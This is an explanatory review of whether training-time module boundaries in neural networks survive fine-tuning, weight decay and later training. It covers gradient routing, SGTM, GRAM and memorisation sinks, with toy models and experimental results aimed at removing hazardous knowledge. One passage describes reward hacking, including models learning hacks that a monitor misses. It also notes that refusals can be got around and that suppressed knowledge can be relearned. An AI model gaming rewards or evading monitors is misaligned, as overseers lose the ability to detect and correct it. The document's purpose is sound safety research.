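# Whether enforced module boundaries in neural networks survive fine-tuning, scale and optimization pressure

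## What is an enforced module boundary, and what would count as its survival?

An enforced module boundary is a training rule that keeps one function of a neural network inside a set of parameters the developers chose beforehand. The function might be knowledge of virology, command of Spanish or a habit of cheating on tests. If the rule works, the developers can inspect those parameters, and can remove the function by switching them off or deleting them while the rest of the network keeps working. Ordinary training spreads many functions over the same parameters, so it is hard to identify the ones that hold a particular function.

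### The parts of a network and the stages of training

Parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what a network computes. Training changes them using one batch of examples at a time. For each batch, the network makes predictions and a loss function measures their error. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

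Current language models are transformers, stacks of near-identical blocks. Each position in the text has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every part of every block reads from this stream and adds its result back. Attention heads move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a layer of simple units, or neurons, that processes each position separately, and much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored there. Developers can reserve weights for a module, but the module's output still goes into the stream that all the other parts read.

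Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, called the adapter, which can be detached later. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training is all the training that happens after pretraining.

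A module is a set of parameters that developers designate in advance for a particular function. The core is everything outside the modules, and it is used on every input. The boundary is the rule that keeps the function in its module. Target data are the examples that teach the function, and general data are all the rest. Ablation means setting a module's parameters or activations (the numbers its neurons output) to zero to see what the core does alone.

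The core alone can usually perform the function to some degree, because it learns some of it from general data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained a small network to compress and redraw the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and its encodings also allowed good reconstructions of 5 to 9, which it had not been trained on. So the fair comparison is a data-filtered model, meaning one trained from scratch without the target data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, applied this standard to single Wikipedia articles. When they retrained without an article, the new model lacked some of its facts but could still fill in others, presumably by inference from related articles, so a clean removal should leave those other facts intact.

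### Four ways to impose a boundary

The most direct way is to limit which parameters an example may change. Cloud and colleagues named this gradient routing. In its simplest form each update becomes

θ ← θ − η · m(z) ⊙ ∇L(z)

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, ∇L(z) for the gradient of the loss on example z, and m(z) for a mask of ones and zeros that depends on the label of z. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so wherever the mask is zero the example changes nothing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. A story with the label "Spanish" runs through the whole network but updates only the reserved part. They note the likeness to LoRA, where the frozen weights also take part in the prediction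 and do not learn from it.

One can instead mask activations according to a text's source. In the NULLs models of Ghosal and colleagues, each source switches on its own small, fixed subset of a pool of extra neurons, while a shared backbone is active for all of them. With the neurons for the Harry Potter books on, the model continued the first sentence of the series with a passage mentioning Hogwarts and Dudley. With them off, it wrote about a city council. Most other sources don't switch on the Harry Potter neurons, but nothing stops the backbone from learning about Hogwarts, so the separation depends on the extra neurons learning those facts before the backbone does.

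The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) restricts the router to a shared pool of experts for all the tokens in a document. In a model with 128 experts, of which 8 are active for any one token, the pool might contain 32. Groups of experts for subjects such as mathematics or code form during training without document labels, and the developers find out afterwards which group serves which subject. Calling these groups modules stretches the word somewhat, since no one designated their content in advance.

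It is also possible to ignore the data and act on the wiring. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the neurons of a layer into groups and penalise connections between them. Their measure is

C = (sum of W² over connections within a group) / (sum of W² over all connections)

where W is the weight of a connection. Training then minimises the usual loss minus λC, with λ setting how much modularity counts. An earlier method, in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), places the neurons in a geometric space and penalises connections in a way that favours local ones.

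The results of Golechha and colleagues suggest that separating a network's wiring does not necessarily give each part a distinct function. Using a training penalty that encourages separation, they made every component of a small transformer fully separable, and it still solved a toy arithmetic task. In an image classifier, one group of neurons was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the groups in a network trained without the penalty also divided up the image classes. In a language model fine-tuned on chemistry, the groups hardly specialised with or without the penalty. The penalty did produce smaller circuits (the subnetworks that carry out a given computation), which are easier to study. But a structural boundary is not much use to someone who wants to delete virology unless something else ties virology to one side.

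Recent systems combine these techniques. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Hazardous text can update only those experts and the router, and the router cannot select those experts on general text. In GRAM, the method from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the data label determines both which modules are active and which parameters are updated.

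### Three meanings of survival

People who say that a boundary "holds" can mean quite different things, and the experiments that support one meaning may be silent on another.

The weakest meaning is absence after ablation: with the module deleted, the core does about as badly on the function as a data-filtered model. When Cloud and colleagues ablated the virology region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters, its loss rose by 1.687 on hazardous-biology text and by 1.939 on ordinary web text. The ablation had damaged the model in general, so the biology figure by itself proved very little. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and retrained it briefly on two biology examples. At the best point of the retraining, the remaining increases were 0.182 on the biology text and 0.032 on the web text. The gap between them is far smaller than the original 1.687 increase,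 but it is much better evidence of localisation.

Resistance to relearning is a stricter criterion. The tester deletes the module, fine-tunes the core on target data and measures how quickly the function returns. Any network can learn virology from enough virology papers, so the data-filtered model is again the reference, and the result depends on the size of the attack. Roland and colleagues used 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, in their main experiments. They expect partial recovery even from data-filtered models if the attacker has much more data or compute.

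Containment under further training is tested by leaving the module attached while the whole network continues training (on instructions, on new documents, or by reinforcement learning). Researchers then ablate the module and test whether the core performs the function. If it does, the function has moved or copied itself across the boundary, which is called re-entanglement. A relearning test cannot rule this out in advance because it removes the module before the extra training starts, so the core and the module don't go through that training together.

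MaxEnt, a method that Roland and colleagues used for comparison, shows how a model can pass the weakest test and fail the others. It fine-tunes a finished model until its predictions on target text are as uncertain as possible. In their experiment with 800 million parameters, the MaxEnt model did badly on the domains it was supposed to lose. But after they fine-tuned it on the 512 sequences, it recovered to near the performance of a model trained on all the data, according to their summary for general readers. MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Containment fails even before any further training, because there is no module and the knowledge sits in shared weights that every later update can change.

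A network with a real module could end up in a similar position. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes how dense training, in which all the modules work together, creates specialists that depend on one another. Suppose a model's core had learned half of what it needs for virology, in a form that is useless without the module's output. Ablating the module would remove the model's ability to do virology, so the model would pass the test, but a little fine-tuning might supply the missing half. If the developers left the module attached and continued training without the mask, the core could also learn that half by itself. This case is hypothetical, but an ablation score alone could not distinguish it from a clean separation.

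Good results on relearning also don't establish that containment will hold. GRAM's ablated models resisted the fine-tuning attack about as well as data-filtered ones, but its developers list the effect of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as unknown and write that post-training "could either reinforce or erode" the separation. Ghosal and colleagues likewise leave open how to post-train a NULLs model without losing the ability to remove its sources.

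### Why people want boundaries, and which kind of survival they need

The most common motive is to remove dangerous knowledge, especially knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The alternative is to filter that knowledge out of the training data, but this requires good labels, which are expensive at the scale of pretraining. Shilov and colleagues cite one classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it means discarding more than 8% of the training data.

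Gradient routing may cope better with missing labels because of an effect its inventors call absorption. Once a module handles some of the target data, related examples without labels tend to update it too. When Cloud and colleagues routed the single token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, tokens they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that dimension.

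Resistance to relearning matters most to a developer who deletes the module and publishes the remaining weights, because anyone can fine-tune them.

Access control is a related aim. A company might want to give advanced virology knowledge only to a vetted biosecurity laboratory. Roland and colleagues argue that existing tools are too blunt for this because users can get around refusals and classifiers, which leave the knowledge in the model, and tiered access grants or withholds a whole model at once. With four modules that switch on and off independently, one training run would produce sixteen versions of the model. But a company that serves such a model will almost certainly post-train it first, probably with the modules attached. If the virology knowledge spreads into the core during post-training, the public version will have it too, so access control depends on containment.

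Auditing also depends on the boundary surviving. A module narrows the search for how a network performs a certain task, and Cloud and colleagues suggest that a strongly active module could also serve as an alarm that the capability is in use. Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring a source's contribution by comparing the model's output with that source's neurons on and off. They also consider takedown requests, such as a newspaper asking for one article to be removed from the model. If half of a module's function has moved elsewhere, studying the module will give an inspector a misleading picture, and an alarm on it will miss some uses of the capability.

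Some researchers want to contain behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) address reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Punishing the hacks that a monitor detects can teach the model hacks that the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged, confine what the model learns from flagged attempts to a removable adapter, and delete the adapter at the end of training. For this to work, the containment has to hold while the reward still favours hacking.

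*Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda, argues more generally for structure of this kind. It calls for empirically verifiable properties, meaning ones that testers can reliably check before deployment. Removal of a capability qualifies, because testers can attack the finished model with adversarial fine-tuning and see whether the capability returns. They can't reliably check in advance that a model will behave well in untested situations, at least without further assumptions.

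As the agenda explains, the fine-tuning check assumes that if some untried input would draw a dangerous output from the model, a small change to the parameters should be enough to draw a dangerous output on an input the testers do have. If this is true and a thorough search finds no such change, the dangerous input does not exist. The main objection, which the agenda also gives, is that fine-tuning may teach the model something it could not do before. In that case the check overstates the danger and developers hold back safe models, which is wasteful but errs on the side of caution.

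It can err in the other direction when training continues. A fine-tuning check applies to the weights the testers had. If the company then runs another round of reinforcement learning with the module attached, the old result applies to the new weights only if the function stayed in its module during that training.

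## Why does training carry a function across a boundary?

The loss depends on the whole network's output, not on which parameters produced it. So once a mask is removed, gradient descent has no particular tendency to keep a function in its module, and some ordinary features of training tend to spread it across the boundary. Another force works against this, and how far the function spreads depends largely on which is stronger.

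### A model with two parameters

The smallest network that can have a boundary has one core parameter a and one module parameter b, and it predicts (a + b)x from an input x. The right answer is x, so the network needs a + b = 1, and any split between the two will do. Let the loss be half the squared error, and scale the inputs so that x² averages 1. Then

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂b = a + b − 1

The gradients are equal because both parameters feed the same sum. Without a mask, if both start at zero, every step moves them by the same amount and each ends at 0.5. Deleting the module then leaves half of the function in the core.

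Now suppose a is masked, so that only b learns, until b reaches 0.9. Both parameters then learn equally from the remaining error of 0.1, and training ends at a = 0.05 and b = 0.95. The core learns little because most of the error is gone before the mask is lifted. Absorption plausibly works in a similar way, with unlabelled target examples giving the core only a weak signal because the module already predicts them fairly well.

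With a + b = 1 the gradient is zero, so gradient descent alone would leave the split at 0.05 and 0.95 indefinitely. Suppose later training raises the target from x to 1.5x, as fine-tuning might if it strengthened the same skill. The error is now 0.5, and each parameter grows by half of that, giving a = 0.30 and b = 1.20. The core's share of the function rises from 5% to 20%, and the function itself is larger. Rewarding the behaviour that a module holds would also tend to raise the core's share.

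Weight decay moves the function without any change of task. It is a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that weights don't grow without limit. In its "decoupled" form the shrinking is separate from the gradient, and the update for the core is

a ← a − η(a + b − 1) − ηλa

where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ the strength of the decay. The update for b has the same form. Subtract one from the other and the gradient terms cancel, which leaves

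(b − a) ← (1 − ηλ)(b − a)

With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, the gap between module and core shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step and halves in about 69,000 steps. The sum a + b settles at about 0.95, where the gradient balances the decay. A network that starts at a = 0.05 and b = 0.95 therefore reaches roughly a = 0.25 and b = 0.70 after 69,000 steps, and about a = 0.36 and b = 0.59 after another 69,000. The loss rises very slightly at the start and is practically flat after some 20,000 steps, so the loss curve alone would not reveal that the function is still moving.

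Weight decay favours an even split because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, compared with about 0.91 for weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

The 69,000 steps are an illustration, not a forecast for any real model. Here a and b are perfect substitutes, whereas a real core would have to build its own version of virology out of different neurons. Deep networks multiply weights across many layers, so the gradients on core and module are rarely equal. Most language models also train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. A core parameter with a long history of zero gradients might therefore correct more than an equal share of the error just after the mask lifts. Under AdamW, momentum and weight decay can also move a parameter while its gradient is zero. In GRAM, the core and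 each module have separate AdamW optimisers.

### Shared streams and shared features

GRAM's layers look rather like the toy model. Roland and colleagues define the output of a layer as

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input, Eᵢ is the core MLP or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on whether that part is on. For virology text, the core and the virology module are both on and their outputs add up, as a and b do. Attention, normalisation and the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back all belong to the core, so the module has to compute with features that the core supplies.

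GRAM's mask also leaks by design. A batch of target data always updates its module, and it also updates the core with a set probability, 0.3 in the experiments on children's stories and 0.5 in those on virology and other dual-use subjects. A higher probability makes the full model better at the function but weakens the separation. In the toy model, a core that learns from half of the batches takes one step for every two that the module takes, and ends up with a third of the function. But the ablated GRAM models were close to data-filtered ones, which is hard to reconcile with a third of the function being in the core, so the toy model must be leaving something out.

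Some features are useful on both sides of a boundary. In Golechha and colleagues' image classifier, the group of neurons that mainly recognised ships also helped recognise aeroplanes and birds, possibly because all three have a pointed front. A network with a boundary between ships and birds would have to duplicate such a feature or keep it in the shared core.

The same difficulty arises with text. In *Memorization Sinks*, an earlier paper by the team behind NULLs, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model of about 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times so that the model would memorise them. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the 100 stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off. Removing ordinary stories damaged the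 model's general language ability more than removing the random strings did. One method removed the random strings very effectively but still worked poorly on the stories. The paper's explanation is that a model can memorise a natural story by adjusting the mechanisms it already uses for language, but cannot do this with a random string.

They also proved that gradient descent memorises in the entangled way in a simple case, a two-layer linear network with a particular starting point, from which training is known to converge to the solution with the smallest weights. Let Δ be the size of the change in output needed to memorise one example, and k the number of directions that the general solution already uses. Storing the example in a direction of its own adds Δ² to the squared size of the weights. Spreading it over the existing directions and one new one adds at most about 2Δ²/k, which is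 less when k is above two. As in the toy model, splitting a quantity into parts reduces the sum of squares, but here no weight decay is necessary. A transformer is not linear, so the proof shows that entanglement can require smaller weights, not that it always does.

### Dependence without leakage

Ghosal and colleagues then tried gradient masking, based on Cloud and colleagues' method. Repeated stories could update only the memorisation neurons of each MLP, and all other stories could update only the remaining neurons. Even with every neuron switched on, the model predicted new stories noticeably worse than an ordinary model, because most of its neurons never learned from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorisation neurons made the predictions even worse, and this further decline grew as training went on.

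The mask had done exactly what it promised, since no repeated story ever changed a general neuron in the masked layers. But it did not stop the module's output from entering the predictions on other text. Suppose the module adds 0.3 to the output on ordinary inputs where the right answer is 1. The core then learns to supply 0.7, and when someone deletes the module the core is 0.3 short. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and they prove a lower bound on the difference between the ablated model and a model that never saw the memorised example:

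difference ≥ N γ (1 − γ)ᴺ c² ‖x‖

Here N is the number of steps since the module's last update, γ is the learning rate, ‖x‖ is the size of the input, and c is the smallest overlap between any two inputs, which the proof assumes is positive. The paper describes the difference as growing with N, but the bound grows for only about 1/γ steps and then shrinks, so the evidence for steady growth comes more from the experiment than from the theorem.

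In co-adaptation, the core comes to depend on a module without learning its function, so ablating the module damages general ability. A tester could confuse this with re-entanglement, in which the core learns the function itself. GRAM partly remedies co-adaptation by switching on a randomly chosen module for some batches of general data (20% of them in the dual-use experiments), so that the core learns to work both with and without modules. Roland and colleagues found that setting this share too high hurts performance, because the modules then interfere with general learning.

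### Why rarely active neurons keep what they learn

The main force against mixing is also called "interference". When a network trains on one text and then on many others, the later updates partly undo what it learned from the first. Knowledge that many texts share is reinforced each time one of them appears, but the network partly forgets details specific to one text before it sees that text again.

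The toy model shows how this could favour a module. Suppose a, in the core, and b, in the module, each hold half of what there is to know about one source, and b is switched off for all other text. Training on other text lowers a from 0.5 to 0.4. When the source returns, training corrects the error of 0.1 by raising both parameters equally, giving a = 0.45 and b = 0.55. If training on other text always removes a fifth of a, each round moves a tenth of what the core holds into the module. After ten rounds a is about 0.17 and b about 0.83, although no mask ever stopped a from learning.

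Ghosal and colleagues built their method on this idea. In each MLP, 70% of the neurons were shared and always active. The rest formed a pool of "memorization sinks", and each story activated the same 30% of that pool every time it was repeated. All active neurons received gradients. With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons still held some of the memorised text. An ordinary model trained on the same repetitions had a loss close to zero. Later in training, the sinks-off loss on the repeated stories was rising, which means the shared neurons were losing what they had memorised, and this is hard to explain without something like interference.

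A smaller experiment tracked the model's loss on a single story that appeared once every 40 steps. Under ordinary training, the loss swung widely as the model repeatedly learned and forgot the story. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower.

Their theoretical account concerns how strongly a set of neurons pushes the model towards the correct next token of a memorised text. After N steps, of which k were on that text, the push satisfies

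shared neurons ≤ γk(1 − c_min) − γ(N − k) ε c_min

sink neurons ≥ γk(1 − c_max) − γ(N − k) ρ ε c_max

The first term in each line represents learning and the second represents forgetting. The constants c_min and c_max bound the probability that the model gives to any one token, and ε measures how much the neurons' activity on the memorised text overlaps with their activity on other text. The important symbol, ρ, is the share of other text on which the sinks are active. It appears only in the second line, so a small ρ protects the sinks but not the shared neurons. The derivation freezes the first layer of the MLP and trains only the second, so it is best read as a description of the mechanism.

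The experiments fit this explanation reasonably well. Activating 30% of the sink neurons for each story worked best. Isolation broke down at 70%, where each sink neuron was also active for most of the other stories. The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier. At 50%, isolation was much weaker, presumably because the repetitions no longer activated the same neurons. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the sink neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Up to half of the gap remained, so the shared neurons may still hold a lot of memorised text.

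NULLs use the same mechanism, and their developers describe a further step in which the sinks fit a fact and so remove the error that would have trained the backbone on it. Interference on shared neurons and the module's early start then reinforce each other, which may be what the toy model of GRAM was missing.

However, this protection depends on the module staying off for most other data, and later training can break this condition. If a company post-trains its model with every module on, the new data disturb the module as much as the core. Decoupled weight decay also shrinks inactive neurons, unless the optimiser skips them.

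Whether a function stays in its module also depends on how many sources teach it. Interference erodes what only one source teaches, while whatever many sources teach is reinforced in the shared neurons. This account therefore gives more reason to expect the odd details of a newspaper article to stay in their module than to expect the same of an ability to reason about infections, because virology papers and ordinary biology texts both teach much of that ability. Ghosal and colleagues tested only the memorisation of repeated text.

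### Wiring and function

If shared connections let functions mix, cutting those connections might keep the functions apart. Ordinary training doesn't separate the connections by itself. Golechha and colleagues took a normally trained image classifier and used a clustering algorithm to look for the best split of a layer into two groups. About 60% of the squared connection weight fell within groups, compared with the 50% expected from a random split.

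The clusterability loss, which penalises connections between groups, separates the wiring and shrinks the circuits without making the groups specialise. When the image classifier was pruned to the parameters that mattered for each class, the circuits had on average 61% more parameters if it had been trained without the penalty. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, a single group typically could not handle an example alone, whether or not training had separated the wiring. The penalty includes nothing about the data, so it can be just as low when every group does a bit of everything.

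Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, looked for the conditions under which separate wiring does lead to separate functions. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons each, and each module saw an image of one handwritten digit. If the two digits were both odd or both even, the network had to name one of them, and otherwise it had to name the other. A neat division of labour is possible, in which each module recognises its own digit and sends the other a single bit, odd or even. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed, and measured structural modularity as

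Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which runs from 0 for a fully connected pair to 0.5 for two modules with no connection. They measured specialisation by reading digits out of each module's activity, by ablating modules, and by correlating their internal states.

Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which researchers would normally call very modular, and it rose sharply only near the maximum. The formula helps explain this. With 25 neurons per module, Q = 0.4 still leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, for a message that needs one bit. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) had already reported that specialisation arises when the connections between two dense sub-networks are extremely sparse.

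Limiting the number of neurons or connections had a clearer effect, and either limit encouraged specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, they divided the work only if each was too small to recognise both digits on its own. Strong correlation between the digits prevented specialisation, because each digit then revealed much about the other. While the network was running, specialisation fell as soon as the modules communicated over many connections, and with noisy images it kept falling because the modules always had more information to exchange.

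A module in a transformer has few of these advantages. It reads the same stream as the core and writes back to it at full width, and large models usually have capacity to spare. But Béna and Goodman gave their modules no labels and waited for specialisation to appear, whereas gradient routing assigns it. Their main measure also counts a digit as present in a module if the other module sent it there. Receiving information differs from learning it, and this matters for a boundary between parameters. A core can carry information about viruses that it received from a module without having learned any virology, and ablating the module would stop the flow.

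Controlling which inputs train which neurons seems to work better than constraining the connections between them. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, the groups of neurons in a layer compete for each image, and the weights between groups are unconstrained. Only the group that responds most strongly produces a nonzero output, so the classification error updates only that group in the layer. One extra loss term favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours even use of the groups across a batch. Without the second term, a group with a small early lead could attract more images, learn more from them and end up with all of them. Mixture-of-experts models need load balancing for a similar reason. On a set of 100 image classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and related classes went to the same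 group about three times as often as expected by chance.

Some specialisation appears even without competition. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies data that fall into clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer. Without labels or a router, many neurons in a plain MLP specialised in a single cluster and responded mainly to its inputs. Ordinary training therefore does not inevitably mix functions. But a developer does not choose where these neurons form, and the clusters may not match the function the developer wants to remove.

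### When the pressure stops

Older research on simulated evolution tested what happens to a modular network after the pressure for modularity ends, which none of these wiring experiments did. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks by random mutation and selection. The networks were usually not modular when the goal stayed the same, but modular networks appeared when the goal kept switching between tasks built from the same sub-problems. In one pair of goals, for example, a network had to determine whether two inputs differed and whether two others differed, then combine the answers with AND in one period and with OR in the next. A network with a separate part for each sub-problem could adapt by changing only the last step.

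Kashtan and Alon then took networks that had become modular and held the goal fixed. Modularity declined, even though the fixed goal didn't penalise it, because there were many non-modular ways to meet the goal and selection no longer favoured networks that could adapt quickly. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later reproduced the emergence of modules under changing goals in a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper.

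Like changing goals, a cost on connections can produce modules. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) selected simulated networks for good performance and low connection cost, and these became significantly more modular than networks selected for performance alone. A connection cost can persist when the goal is constant, so it is a better model than changing goals for a boundary that has to last. But it would not by itself tie a particular function to a particular place.

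The analogy between evolution and the training of language models is loose. In the two-parameter model, random mutation would drift among the splits with a + b = 1, because they perform equally well. Gradient descent stays at one point on that line until weight decay or a new task moves it. A boundary in a language model could therefore last for some time after its mask is removed. How long would depend on how much the later training requires of the function, how strong the weight decay is, and whether the module stays off for everything else.

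## How much leaks into the rest of a gradient-routed network?

Part of a function can end up in the core even while the mask is on, because labels miss some of the target data, the mask may not cover all the relevant weights, and the network also learns part of the function from general data. In small language models, missed labels do surprisingly little damage if the mask covers every layer. Knowledge that the network also learns from general data is a harder problem, because a mask cannot assign it to only the core or only the module.

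### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues called their first method for removing a function from a language model "expand, route, ablate". They trained a model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about trees. They counted any story containing a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland" as target data, about a fifth of the total. They expanded the model by adding 64 neurons to the MLPs in five of its eight layers. During training they routed the target stories to these neurons. Afterwards they deleted the neurons and trained the model very briefly on 64 general stories to repair the damage.

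The mask's strength depended on the word. "Tree" never occurs in the general stories, so it got the full mask, which multiplied the original neurons' learning rate by −0.75 and so pushed them away from predicting the word. "Bird" is about four times as common in tree stories as elsewhere, and the original neurons learned from it at roughly a quarter of the normal rate. All neurons learned as usual from words such as "the", and three of the eight layers had no mask. The core therefore learned a good deal from tree stories by design.

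To imitate poor labelling, Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the tree stories and treated the rest as general data. Data filtering gave the most robust removal when labels were complete, but gradient routing removed more whenever labels were missing. With half of the tree stories labelled, gradient routing raised the loss on tree stories by about 0.5, against about 0.3 for filtering, according to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an online post written in favour of the method. Gradient routing also worsened performance on general stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

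Another modular method, DEMix, did badly on the same test. It replaces each MLP with two experts, one for general stories and one for tree stories, and only one is active for any given story. Unless every tree story had a label, deleting the tree expert improved the model's predictions of tree stories. The general expert had trained on far more text, including all the unlabelled tree stories, while the tree expert had trained only on the labelled ones.

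Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption. Their module helps predict unlabelled tree stories, so it can reduce the error that would otherwise train the core. DEMix switches its tree expert off for those stories, so the expert cannot do this. *Selective modularity* warns that any design that switches a module off for target data risks the same failure.

Absorption also seems to extend to unlabeled words. In the virology model described earlier, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, such as "RNA" and "vaccine". Excluding them from the calculation reduced the remaining increase in loss on hazardous-biology text only from 0.182 to 0.171.

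Another possible explanation is that deletion simply damaged the model. To check this, Cloud and colleagues added and deleted neurons in a model without routing, then repaired the model, and the deletion made almost no difference. They also worried about an "internal tug of war", in which the core lowers the probability of routed words while the module raises it. Deleting the module would then leave a model that avoids the word "tree" but still knows about trees. Their preliminary measurements count against this. On tree stories, the ablated model had a higher loss than a data-filtered model on the unrouted words and a lower loss on the routed ones.

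That lower loss is a sign of leakage, since it means the core predicted words like "tree" better than a model that had never trained on a tree story. Some sample stories fit this reading. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the data-filtered model made the tree a character called Bob, who goes to a shop for thread. The ablated model's sentences were broken, but they described squirrels sitting on a branch. Two samples from each model are weak evidence, though a core that learned from most of the words in tree stories might well write like this.

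### A mask on every layer

Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking (SGTM) to close these gaps. It handles training data in three ways, depending on the label.

| Data | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled target data | Core and module | Module |
| Labelled general data | Core, with the module set to zero | Core |
| Unlabelled data | Core and module | Core and module |

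On labelled target data, backpropagation computes every gradient as usual, but SGTM sets the core's gradients to zero before the optimiser applies the update. On labelled general data, the module's parameters are set to zero during the prediction, so the core learns to work without the module. The module learns nothing from these examples because its activations are zero too. Unlabelled examples, including any target data that the labels missed, get ordinary training. After training, the developers permanently set the module's parameters to zero.

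The risky labelling mistake is to mark a target example as general data, because the module is then off and the core learns from the example in full. SGTM therefore uses this label only for examples that a classifier is confident are general. In the main experiments, Shilov and colleagues gave it to a random 25% of the general data in one case and 10% in the other, and left the rest unlabelled.

SGTM also applies the mask at a different point in the calculation. An MLP computes

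a = σ(W₁h)

y = W₂a

where h is the input from the residual stream, a is the activity of the neurons, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and y is the output that goes back into the stream. W₂ is the "down-projection", so called because the stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons. Its gradient is

∂L/∂W₂ = (∂L/∂y) aᵀ

Cloud and colleagues masked ∂L/∂a, the gradient on the activity of the core neurons. This stops W₁ from learning, because its gradient has to pass through a. But the gradient for W₂ doesn't depend on ∂L/∂a. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 2 on a Spanish story, and ∂L/∂y is 0.5 for one dimension of the output. The gradient on the weight that connects them is 0.5 × 2 = 1, with or without the mask. The neuron will keep responding to the same inputs, but it can learn a new output for Spanish text. The output matrix in attention has the same leak.

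Masking activations also disturbs the layers below, because their gradients pass through ∂L/∂a as well. Those layers learn as if the core neurons didn't respond to changes in the stream. SGTM computes all the gradients correctly and then discards the ones for the core's parameters, including W₂. The other gradients are unaffected, which makes it practical to mask every layer.

Shilov and colleagues tested how much the down-projections matter by letting target data update them in some versions of SGTM trained on Wikipedia. These versions kept more general knowledge than full SGTM, but their trade-off between keeping general knowledge and removing biology was worse than full SGTM's and even data filtering's. The leak through W₂ therefore seems to matter in practice. Cloud and colleagues' original method did worse still, with final losses about equal to those of a filtered model 20% of the way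 through training.

### A measure of leakage in tokens

The main test of leakage used a model with 64 million parameters and the children's stories in two languages. There were 466 million tokens of the English originals and 718 million tokens of Spanish, translated by a language model. Spanish was the target. Because the labels were certain, Shilov and colleagues could hide any share of them and measure the effect. The embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, were part of the core but stayed open to Spanish throughout. They had to learn from both languages because many Spanish tokens never occur in the English stories.

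With 1% of the Spanish data unlabelled, the ablated SGTM model had nearly the same loss on Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its final English loss was slightly worse, at about the level a model with a 99% filter had reached four fifths of the way through training. In a wider comparison of simulated classifiers, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering unless the classifier caught every Spanish story. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories.

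To express leakage as a number, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. The results give a curve that relates the number of Spanish tokens in training to the loss on Spanish. They then took the loss of an ablated SGTM model, looked up the number of tokens that gives an ordinary model the same loss, and calculated

leakage = (Spanish tokens that an ordinary model needs for this loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

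In one run, 20% of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The ablated model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish data was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

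With a leakage of 0.007, the core could hold much more than 0.7% of the model's Spanish skill, because a model learns far more from its first million tokens of a language than from its hundredth million. The absolute amount of leakage also grows with the number of missed labels. If 40% of the Spanish data is unlabelled, a leakage of 0.02 would be equivalent to ordinary training on 5.7 million tokens.

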